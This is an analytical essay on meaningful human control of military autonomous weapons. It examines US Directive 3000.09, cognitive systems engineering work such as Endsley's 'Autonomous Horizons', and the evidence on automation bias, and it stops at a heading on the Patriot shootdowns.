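# Meaningful human control of military AI, seen through cognitive systems engineering

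## Meaningful human control and what the US directive requires

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for the use of force in war that would require people to have real, not merely formal, control over weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves. Governments and campaigners have argued about what it should require since 2013, mostly in Geneva at meetings under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The United States rejects the phrase and instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a rule the Pentagon laid down in Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and kept when it reissued the directive in January 2023.

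The dispute over wording reflects a practical worry that a person can approve an attack without being able to notice that it is a mistake, because the screen shows too little or the next recommendation comes too soon. People also tend to accept a machine's output instead of checking other evidence, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. A rule that requires only human approval addresses neither problem.

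### Autonomous weapons and the loop

Most of the debate uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Engaging a target means using force against it. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, and some older weapons meet it. The Israeli Harpy, a drone used against enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in 2025, reportedly qualifies too. It can search for a target and strike it without a radio link to an operator.

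A second vocabulary sorts weapons by the human's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets a person has chosen. With a human on the loop, the weapon chooses and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the weapon is active. Human Rights Watch published this scheme more than a decade ago, and the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* notes that it is still widely used.

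The labels are convenient but misleading, because what a machine can do doesn't determine what its users let it do. The same article notes that C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, could fall under any of the three headings depending on how its crew uses it that day. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, and the company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final call on each target. The researcher Heather Roff went further in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, saying that talk of a human "in the loop" may get in the way of thinking about what is wrong with autonomous systems. *Controlling Command*, an essay published by the US National Defense University, considers which tasks the human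 controls and when the human intervenes, as well as the human's position relative to the loop.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a small British organisation named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons for legality. In April 2013 it called on the British government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. Later that year, in a memorandum for delegates in Geneva, it divided the idea into elements. First, the operator and those who plan the attack must know enough about the target area, why something has been identified as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have in that area. Second, a person must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable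 for the outcome.

Two features of this proposal shaped what followed. It required control over each individual attack, so a commander's general authorisation at the start of a campaign would not be enough. It also made knowledge a condition of control. A person who presses a button without knowing why the target is on the screen meets the proposal's second element but lacks the knowledge required by the first.

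This is also where policy overlaps with cognitive systems engineering, the study and design of people and machines as one system doing cognitive work. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods named the field in 1983, a few years after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, where operators had misread the state of the plant from their instruments. They proposed studying the joint cognitive system, meaning the people and machines that together perform a task. For an air-defence crew, that would include the radar, the software that classifies tracks, the display, the operator and the officer who gives permission to fire. On this view, control depends on how these parts work together in the time available, and a person's presence alone is weak evidence of it. Policymakers then have to ask what the operator must be able to know and do. The US Air Force report "Autonomous Horizons" (2015) took up much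 the same question for aircrews and their machines, and it is also a useful question for assessing the text of the US directive.

### The directive, clause by clause

The first version of the directive, dated 21 November 2012, defined an autonomous weapon as one that acts without further intervention "by a human operator", the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The Department of Defense's current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits the word "human", but the meaning is the same because its glossary defines an operator as a person. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the rewrite, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense.

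The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation | Approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks individual targets or a specific group of them | Possibly nothing: homing missiles of the "fire and forget" kind belong here | Not needed |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Step in and end the engagement before damage becomes unacceptable | Needed, except for certain defensive uses against objects |
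| Other autonomous | The weapon | The definition demands nothing | Needed, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

The difference between the first row and the others is smaller than it looks. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected and time the shot. It stays semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. The definition sets no standard for how well the operator makes that decision, so the weapon stays in the category with lighter requirements whether the operator checks each suggestion against other evidence or accepts every one in two seconds.

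The phrase "specific target group" is also hard to apply. The glossary gives as examples a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla, and rules out a general class such as a model of tank. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The wording does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks in the area. If it may, it is hard to say that a human selected them.

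Paragraph 1.2.a, the directive's central rule, requires the Pentagon to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "judgment". This rule governs design, while paragraph 1.2.b separately requires the people who authorise or operate a weapon to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. Article 36 wanted human judgment tied to a single attack, but the directive does not require this. The closest it comes to limiting how much one decision can cover is to require that a weapon complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do this must break off or request further input.

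Paragraph 1.2.a.(3) is the part of the directive most relevant to cognitive systems engineering. So that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets, it requires an interface that trained people can readily understand, for instance by showing which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are sensible, but they all concern the machine. Unlike Article 36, the paragraph does not call for information about the target, why it was selected or its surroundings, and it does not mention how long the operator will have. An operator could therefore have a fully compliant interface, understand the weapon well, and still know little about what it is about to hit.

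Other clauses fill part of that gap. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment, and must keep reviewing training and doctrine so that operators understand the system's limits under realistic conditions. Tests must cover realistic surroundings and opponents who adapt, and developers must retest when they change the software. The glossary lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure, along with coding errors and enemy jamming. In the glossary, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not never engaging targets.

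The heaviest procedural requirement applies to most autonomous weapons that can kill. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design has the capabilities needed for human judgment. Before the weapon enters service, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief. This time they verify a demonstration that interfaces, doctrine and training together allow that judgment. This second check comes closest to treating the crew and the weapon as a joint cognitive system, because it looks at the combination. However, it sets no measure of performance, so the officials need not see how often operators catch a wrong target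 or how long they take. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four groups of weapons from senior review: semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode; supervised weapons that defend manned bases, ships and other platforms against sudden or massed attack; supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels; and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force. In the last three groups, the targets must be objects ("materiel"). A massed missile attack, which the second group covers, leaves the supervising operator the least time to supervise. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Paragraph 1.2.a still applies under both the exemptions and the waiver, so the weapons must still allow appropriate judgment.

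Paragraph 1.1.b.(7), by contrast, excludes systems from the directive altogether if they "are not weapon systems". This excludes decision-support software, which finds, ranks or recommends targets without itself applying force, when it is not part of a weapon. The directive's rules on interfaces, testing and judgment then do not apply to the software, even when its output decides what a weapon will strike. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has pointed out that the draft text under discussion in Geneva would not cover such software either.

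### Is there a human in the loop?

According to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the directive requires an informed human decision before the use of force, made by someone accountable for it. It does not require a person to approve each attack. Horowitz writes that the drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop."

Horowitz illustrated the point with the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly, but when more missiles come in than a person can track, the operator switches it to a mode in which it fires automatically. People exercise judgment twice, when the command authorises the system and when the operator switches it to automatic. A harder example is an imagined air-to-air missile that flies beyond radio contact, searches for a target using image recognition and cannot be called back.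 Horowitz argued that this missile differs from today's radar-guided missiles only in having a smarter seeker, since a commander has still authorised force and an operator has still launched it.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the standard more strictly, saying that in practice commanders and operators must keep the ability to understand, intervene in and override the system. Horowitz's missile, which cannot be recalled, would fail that test. The directive's text favours Horowitz on the main point, because it includes the power to override in the definition of only one class, operator-supervised weapons. However, paragraph 1.2.f binds AI functions in weapons to the Pentagon's ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. It is not obvious how the missile would meet that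 principle.

In 2026 a Pentagon official gave a quite different account. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from a Washington news outlet, quotes the official as saying that the department maintains in Directive 3000.09 that "a human operator has always been in ...". This misdescribes the directive, which defines, permits and regulates weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input. The statement would be true if the loop meant the whole military operation, since somebody always orders the mission. But it would then apply to every weapon fired on orders, and the public would still not know who checks the target. Horowitz had complained of this confusion a year earlier and proposed dropping loop language for everything except nuclear weapons, where US policy did promise a human in the loop.

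None of this means that the United States uses such weapons for attack. Just Security found no report that the country had fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no official denial that it had. Nine months after the directive was reissued in 2023, the Pentagon would not say which systems had gone through senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

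### Flexible or vague

The US government has defended the word "appropriate" for years. A 2018 government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, calls it "a flexible term" because no single level of judgment fits every case. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon adviser, gave the fullest recent defence in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October 2026. They argued that autonomy is a spectrum, and that a weapon's place on it depends on both its technology and how people choose to use it. Militaries have fielded weapons with some autonomy for decades. People who demand a ban may have in mind anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides for itself whom to kill, and a rule written for one would be absurd for the other. Horowitz and Kahn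 also distinguished three stages: the decision to start an operation, the choice of targets within it, and the use of a particular weapon. Decision-support systems belong to the second stage, where humans still decide whether to go ahead.

The American objection to "meaningful human control" follows from this. Horowitz wrote in 2025 that the phrase implies a degree of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones. For example, nobody supervises an artillery shell in flight.

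Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissued directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security problems of autonomous weapons. The directive's central standard has no formal or agreed definition, and a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations, cited by Just Security, presented this vagueness as deliberate. The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", is hardly better defined. Britain's defence ministry has combined the two vocabularies and speaks of meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. According to SIPRI, the Geneva experts spent much of 2025 on "context-appropriate human control and judgment".

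Horowitz and Kahn are right that one fixed level of human involvement would not suit both a ship's last defence against missiles and a robot tank in a town. But a standard can let the level vary with the situation and still require evidence, for each weapon, that the level chosen lets its operators recognise a wrong target and stop the attack in the time they will have. The directive comes close to this by requiring a demonstration before fielding, though it leaves the approving officials to decide what must be demonstrated.

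### The rules at the end of 2026

The US directive is now under revision. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch warned in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* that a January Pentagon memorandum on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement of appropriate human judgment. Later events count against that reading. The Pentagon kept citing the directive as its policy, and on 5 June the White House ordered an update of it in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*. Both would be odd if the directive's main requirement no longer applied. The White House memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue a new version and required a review every year after that. It also places accountability for military AI in the chain of command and not with outside regulators, as Nguyen and Horowitz observed in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

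The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have issued a revised directive since, and its public directives site still carries the January 2023 version. Plans for the organisation that would use such weapons are moving faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and by 2 December an internal memorandum had set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

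Experts disagree about what the new text should cover. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that commands drones and assigns their targets, once it can select and engage targets without an operator. They argue that the decision to kill is moving from the munition to that software. Horowitz and Kahn keep command software separate from autonomous weapons because humans are still involved between the software's recommendation and the strike. The disagreement is therefore about how much those humans do, which the wording of a definition cannot settle.

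On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's requirements for appropriate levels of human judgment and senior review into law. It would also add detail that the directive lacks. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to let operators supervise and stop them, provide adequate monitoring data, fall back to manual control and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work as expected, although the department's budget request that year cut the office's funds by two-thirds. These provisions list what the machine must offer, but NOTUS noted that the bill does not describe what the human judgment would look like. Horowitz and Kahn dislike its dozens of pages of "micro-level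 regulation", although Horowitz told NOTUS that a law putting humans at the centre of decisions on force would be worth having. In mid-October the provisions were still a Senate draft.

At the weapons convention's review conference in Geneva in November, a clear majority of states initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. But the conference works by consensus, and Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that by 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer referred to prohibitions and restrictions. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle what it will contain or whether it will be binding. Russia and the United States can each veto any decision on those questions.

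## Human-machine teaming and "Autonomous Horizons"

The states meeting in Geneva have not agreed on what a person must know and do to control a weapon. Engineers who study cockpits and control rooms have worked on a similar question for much longer. In June 2015 Mica Endsley, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, applied their findings to military machines in *Autonomous Horizons* (US Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, 2015). The report is advisory; according to its disclaimer, the office makes no decisions on Air Force policy and its views may differ from the Pentagon's. Endsley's volume covers how people and machines work together. A second volume, by Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues (2019), covers how the Air Force should develop autonomous systems.

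### Five problems with automation

Endsley began with past problems with automation, which tends to be brittle. It works well in the situations its designers planned for and needs a person to deal with everything else. Endsley expected better software to reduce this need but not remove it, because more complicated machines have more bugs and more parts that can fail, and an enemy will create situations that no designer considered.

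People who watch a machine work are often badly placed to step in, because they notice problems late and then need time to find out what has gone wrong. Engineers call this being "out of the loop", and it can happen to someone whom a policy document would describe as "on the loop". Endsley gave three causes: displays leave out information the person needs, attention to a monitoring task can decline after as little as 30 minutes, and people take in information more passively when they watch a task than when they do it.

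Automation can also add work. In airliners it has often reduced work during the cruise, when crews had little to do, and increased it around take-off and landing, when they were already busy. Designers make this worse when they automate whatever they can and leave the crew a jumble of remaining tasks.

Software that recommends decisions, for example by suggesting or classifying targets, can slow decisions because people weigh the recommendation together with what they already know. It also doesn't reliably improve accuracy, because bad advice leads people into mistakes. Endsley preferred software that flags problems in a plan after a person has made it, when the machine's answer can no longer bias the choice. In targeting, an officer would pick the target and the software would then flag, for example, a clinic next door.

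The last problem is that crews may trust a machine too much and stop checking it, or trust it too little and stop using it. How much they should trust it depends on how well it does a particular task in a particular situation, so a single reliability figure is a poor guide. Crews also lose trust quickly after a failure and regain it slowly.

Endsley's later article *From Here to Autonomy* describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less aware its operators are of the situation and the less able they are to take over when they must.

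### Flexible autonomy and shared situation awareness

Endsley's remedy starts by splitting each function into four parts: carrying out actions, monitoring and combining information, generating options, and choosing among them. A machine can do more or less of each, and the common combinations form six levels of autonomy. At the first level, a person does everything. At the second, the machine carries out what a person has decided, as when a smart weapon flies to a target someone picked. At the third, it combines sensor data into a picture of the situation. At the fourth, it lists and ranks options, such as targets. At the fifth, supervisory control, it runs the whole function while a person sets goals and can step in. At the sixth, full autonomy, it runs the function and no one can step in.

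People generally find it easier to stay aware of a situation when a machine gathers information or carries out tasks than when it generates options or chooses among them. Endsley therefore advised designers to automate only where necessary, to use the lowest level of automation that will do the job, and to be cautious about software that generates options or makes decisions. This includes target-recommendation software, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover when it is not part of a weapon.

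The level can change with circumstances. Under flexible autonomy, the airman and the machine pass control of a function, or even of a whole aircraft, back and forth. The airman normally decides when to transfer control, based on five things: whether the machine can be trusted with this task now, whether its work can be checked as it happens, how much harm an error would do, how badly the mission needs the machine's speed or reach, and how easy the machine is to understand and predict.

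Such handovers depend on situation awareness, which Endsley defined in 1988 as having three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is there, level 2 is understanding what it means, and level 3 is projecting what will happen next. For a radar operator, level 1 might be seeing a dot with a height and a speed. At level 2, the operator understands that the dot is an aircraft descending towards the base without answering radio calls. At level 3, the operator expects it to be within striking distance in a minute.

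The airman and the software need to share this awareness, and having the same data doesn't guarantee that they will. For example, a pilot may be trying to abort a landing while the autopilot continues it. Endsley wanted each side to communicate its goals, current tasks, interpretation of the data and expectations. A screen that labels the dot "hostile" gives the operator the software's conclusion without the reasons for it or a forecast, so the operator has little to check it against.

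### Force, and the machine that cannot wait

Section 4.1.3 of *Autonomous Horizons* applies all this to weapons. It restates the 2012 version of the directive as requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise human judgment, but omits the qualifier "appropriate levels". Endsley took this to imply that the airman is ultimately in control, is responsible for decisions, and needs a high degree of awareness of both the system and its surroundings, whereas the directive's interface clause covers only the system. Endsley's executive summary goes further and calls human decision making on the use of force "a fundamental requirement", which it describes as in keeping with Pentagon directives. This is stricter than the directive, which permits autonomous weapons.

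Yet the section just before it allows the machine to act on its own in three situations: when the airman is unconscious or out of contact, when there is too little time for a human decision, as with an incoming missile, and when an event such as a crash is imminent. If the machine responds to the missile with a hard turn or flares, this does not conflict with humans deciding on the use of force. But if it launches an interceptor, the machine is deciding to use force, and the fundamental requirement has an exception.

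Horowitz defended the Phalanx gun by arguing that people had already made the decision when they switched it to automatic. That argument would remove the conflict, but Endsley did not make it. Endsley asked that the machine show clearly what it is doing and that a manual override be available. An override is of little use, though, if the task was automated because nobody could react in time.

Endsley's main example of full autonomy is a much easier case. The F-16's ground-collision system takes control at the last possible instant, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. Zacharias (2015) told Congress in *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems* that the system had already been credited with saving two pilots. A needless pull-up usually does little harm, whereas an interceptor's hit on a friendly aircraft cannot be undone. Whether a machine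 may act first should therefore depend on the harm a false alarm would do as well as on the time available. Endsley listed risk among the airman's reasons for choosing autonomy, but not among the conditions for automatic takeover.

In a passage that Endsley quoted, the directive forbids semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from picking new targets after losing their communications link. The vehicle may still fly home by itself.

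### The dispute over levels

Three years earlier, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) had advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. The board, an independent advisory committee, had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and found them counterproductive because they focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. They also implied that a vehicle operates at one level for a whole mission, but a drone may navigate by itself while a person controls its weapons.

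The board instead wanted designers to ask three questions about each system. The first is who does which thinking, from the sensor operator up to the mission commander. The second is how that division changes during the mission. The third is what the design gives up. For example, a design may produce the best result in expected situations but cope badly with surprises.

Endsley's scheme avoids some of this criticism because each function has its own level and the level can change. Zacharias, who succeeded Endsley, told Congress that Air Force researchers accepted both the board's framework and flexible levels. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defended the approach, arguing that changes to the underlying model could resolve some doubts about its use in design. But according to Canellas and Haga (2020), Thomas Sheridan, who originated the levels in 1978,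 explained that they were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation".

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, at a Florida research institute, had a more basic objection. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) called levels an incomplete model for designing teams because they largely ignore how the members depend on one another. *Coactive Design* (2014) extended the criticism to flexible autonomy and to task allocation in general. Designers who let tasks be reassigned must work out what to reassign and when, and it is hard to predict how each change will affect the rest of the work. Even a perfect division of tasks leaves out the coordination between them. The same criticism applies to the Defense Science Board's framework, which also allocates functions between human and computer.

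Their alternative, coactive design, starts from interdependence, which they define as the relationships that parties use to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. Hard dependencies must be met for the work to proceed, while soft ones offer a chance to do it better. Meeting one dependency can create another. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to find the way then needs some means of telling the dog where to go.

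The same thing happens when an air-defence crew relies on software to classify aircraft. The crew now needs a way to find out when a classification is doubtful and a way to correct the software. A chart that assigns "classify" to the machine and "approve" to the human shows neither need. Johnson and colleagues turn such needs into three design requirements: each party must be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do, and direct it.

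The Florida institute's team used the method to win the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which 26 teams from eight countries attempted three disaster-response tasks with a simulated robot. The result is encouraging, but the teams differed in their programmers and operators as well as their design methods, and the contest did not test whether operators could stop an attack.

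For weapons rules, Johnson and Bradshaw's objection matters more than which list of levels is used. A weapon can satisfy a rule requiring a human "on the loop" while giving that human no way to tell that the machine's assessment is uncertain. Observability, predictability and directability come closer to what the supervisor needs.

### A technical language for weapons rules

Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga, then both at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed in 2016 that weapons negotiators adopt the language of cognitive systems engineering. They blamed the stalled talks in Geneva on the lack of a shared technical vocabulary. Article 36 wanted operators to have "adequate contextual information", while the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another group that favours a ban, wanted "full contextual and situational awareness". These phrases were too vague to show how far the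 two groups agreed, or whether a given display would meet either requirement. If such wording became law, each government or manufacturer would decide what it meant. Operators could then be held responsible for weapons that they did not control in practice.

Canellas and Haga suggested regulating function allocation, the design decision about which tasks go to the human, which go to the machine, and when tasks pass between them. They took five requirements from a review by the engineers Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett. A hypothetical air-defence system can illustrate these requirements. Its software identifies incoming missiles and fires at them unless the crew vetoes the engagement.

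1. **Each party must be capable of each function it receives.** The crew must be able to recognise a wrongly identified aircraft. It can't do so if the console shows only the software's verdict.
2. **Each party must be capable of all its functions together.** An operator who can judge one track may fail when also answering the radio and watching the launchers.
3. **The allocation must work with reasonable teamwork.** The software has to pass on its grounds for firing, and the crew needs a way to spare one aircraft without switching off the defence against everything else.
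4. **The allocation must support the dynamics of the work.** A veto that is practical against one missile may be useless against ten.
5. **The allocation must result from deliberate design.** The crew should not hold the veto merely because it was the one task left after engineers had automated the rest.

The proposal also shows a mismatch between authority and responsibility, because in this example the software has the authority to fire but the crew may have to answer for whom it hits. Canellas and Haga argued that responsibility for an outcome should be considered together with the authority to perform the function that produced it. They pointed to airline cockpits, where pilots remain responsible for safety while the autopilot does much of the flying. Researchers have counted such mismatches in cockpits and simulated pilots' workload under different designs. Canellas and Haga knew of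 no such simulation for autonomous weapons.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof had objected that a similar technical scheme was more detailed than a legal document needs to be. Canellas and Haga replied that regulators who do not understand a system's complexities leave loopholes for those who build it. They are right about the risk, but their own list doesn't remove it, because "capable" and "reasonable" need numbers before anyone can test a weapon against them, much as "appropriate" does in the directive. A machine that could uphold the laws of war unaided would also meet the five requirements without a human, so people who believe it is morally necessary for humans to make the decision to kill would have to add that rule themselves.

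### From control to design requirements

Researchers in NATO countries have since tried to turn meaningful human control into something engineers can build. Boardman and Butcher presented a paper at a NATO workshop in 2019 on maintaining human control of AI-enabled systems and the difficulty of achieving it. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) draws on that paper, among other works, to argue for using more cognitive engineering in this debate. A team design pattern is a reusable template, usually a diagram, that shows how a team of people and machines divides roles and coordinates. The 2025 paper proposes five patterns, each with its own demands on the people in control.

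| Pattern | How people exercise control | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One person directs the machine as it acts | Situation awareness and a reliable link | Small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time | A team directs it together | Awareness spread across the team, and good communication | Reaper drone and its crew |
| Prior | A person gives precise instructions beforehand | The ability to foresee what the machine will encounter | Harpy anti-radar drone |
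| Goal-based | A person sets a goal and the machine works out the actions | The same foresight, plus an understanding of how the machine pursues goals | Fictional microdrones that hunt people by face |
| Human-machine teaming | People and machines work jointly and communicate when needed | Justified trust in the team | Imagined house search by two soldiers and two robots |

The patterns are useful because they can rule out a weapon. Van Diggelen and colleagues judged that the face-hunting microdrones fail because no operator could realistically predict how they would treat lookalikes, half-hidden faces or a target surrounded by bystanders. They thought the Harpy can pass because its user has to predict at most two hours of searching, and because its makers did not design it for unpredictable places such as cities.

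That judgment shows a difficulty with control exercised in planning. In another of their examples, a drone flying a planned route over a village comes upon an unexpected funeral. They count this as a failure of foresight that could mean a loss of control. If so, whether the planner had control depends partly on events after launch. An official approving the weapon cannot check those events, but could check whether the rules for its use confine it to places where surprises are rare.

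In battle, a fast pace, jammed links and large numbers of machines favour the later patterns in the table, while unpredictability and high risk favour the earlier ones. An air-defence crew under heavy attack may face all of these conditions at once. Van Diggelen and colleagues want a compelling reason before anyone uses a more complex pattern.

They support the patterns with argument and examples but report no test with participants. Zacharias told Congress about a two-year study, sponsored by the Air Force, of trust in the F-16's ground-collision system. Researchers worked with engineers, managers, test pilots and operational pilots to identify what had shaped trust in the system. The study concerned whether pilots would accept a system that saves them from crashing. A test of these patterns would instead have to measure whether crews can catch a weapon's mistakes.

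### Is the machine a teammate?

Calling a machine a teammate may suggest that it understands the mission and shares the soldiers' aims. Endsley saw part of this danger and advised against human-like avatars and glib conversation, which can lead people to overestimate what a system can do. The word "teammate" could also blur responsibility, because software cannot answer for a decision before a court martial as a human can. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledged that responsibility is harder to assign when more parties, and more varied ones, share control, and that people can evade it more easily when their control is less direct. They also judged control through teaming "not yet feasible", partly because language models were not good enough teammates. Models have improved a great deal since then, but that has not made them easier to hold accountable.

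Defenders of teaming can answer that the term describes how humans and machines should coordinate their work and does not give the machine moral standing. Endsley's covering letter leaves "authority and responsibility for warfare" with airmen, and Johnson and colleagues concede that terms such as "teamwork" are too abstract to guide designers until someone translates them into control algorithms, interfaces and behaviours. This answers the first worry better than the second, because good coordination does not determine who is to blame when the team kills the wrong person. A military that adopts teaming still has to name the person responsible for each engagement and give that person the information and the power to stop it.

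## Automation bias and loss of situation awareness

A person who has the power to stop an attack may still not notice when to use it. Critics who doubt that human approval is a safeguard build their argument on this gap:

1. A person controls an attack only if that person can detect a wrong recommendation and reject it.
2. Under known conditions, people who supervise machines often cannot do this.
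3. A person's approval of an attack therefore does not show that the person controlled it.

Few people in the debate would reject the first premise, and Article 36 asked for much the same thing in 2013. The dispute is mostly about the second premise.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on bad advice, for instance by approving a strike on an ambulance that the software has labelled a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the machine raised no alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes evidence of both from settings such as aviation. Omissions are easy to overlook in targeting. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes software that determines which options reach a commander. The commander may carefully study a building the software highlighted and never learn which options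 it left out.

Reliance on a machine is automation bias only when the operator trusts it more than its performance warrants and neglects other evidence. An operator who has no other evidence may reasonably accept the machine's answer, but still cannot catch its mistakes. The critics' conclusion therefore does not depend on operators being lazy or gullible.

### Approval rates and control

Suppose targeting software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. One reviewer checks each recommendation against other intelligence, while another ignores the evidence and rejects 50 at random.

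| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations approved | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 40 | 2 or 3 |
| Wrong ones approved | 10 | about 47 |
| Right ones rejected | 10 | about 47 |

An official who sees only the 95% approval rate cannot tell these reviewers apart. A low rate would be no more informative, since a reviewer who rejected half the list at random would still approve about 25 wrong targets. To measure control, the official has to know which recommendations were wrong. In war, the official may learn this late or never, but in an exercise the testers can plant the errors. They would have to test for omissions separately, because a threat or a family that the software never flagged is not among the 1,000 recommendations.

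### Why good automation makes supervision harder

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where the operator had to take over when something went wrong. Skills fade without practice, but an emergency demands more skill than usual. Operators who run a plant by hand also have a mental picture of its current state. Some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build it up. An operator who has to take over in a hurry starts without it.

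Employers sometimes make operators keep a log so that they stay attentive. Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, an operator can press a button marked "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

A person cannot verify a computer's decisions as it makes them, because organisations install the computer to decide faster than a person and take more factors into account. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the organisation automated the decision because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear what that judgment can add. Bainbridge called checking the computer in this way "an impossible task". In targeting it is not always impossible, because an officer may know something the software does not, such as that refugees moved into a building that morning. But the officer needs time to remember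 this and a screen that identifies the building.

Experiments lend some support to Endsley's 2017 "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation leaves operators less ready to step in. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

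A more reliable machine may still be safer overall. If its errors fell from 50 to five per 1,000 and its reviewer stopped catching any, five wrong targets would get through, compared with ten under the careful reviewer above. But the human approval would then add nothing to safety, so a government could not honestly cite it as the safeguard.

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. As machines took over more of a task, people had less work and performed better while the automation functioned, but they performed worse when it failed and were less aware of the situation. These losses were most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to selecting actions, which is roughly where target recommendation starts.

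In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported that they had not found this trade-off in realistic simulations with professional nuclear operators. Their result is evidence against treating the trade-off as universal. Experienced crews with many displays and colleagues to consult may stay aware of the situation when a lone volunteer in a laboratory would not. It is less clear whether an air-defence crew with a minute to decide is more like the nuclear operators or the volunteer.

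### The Patriot shootdowns

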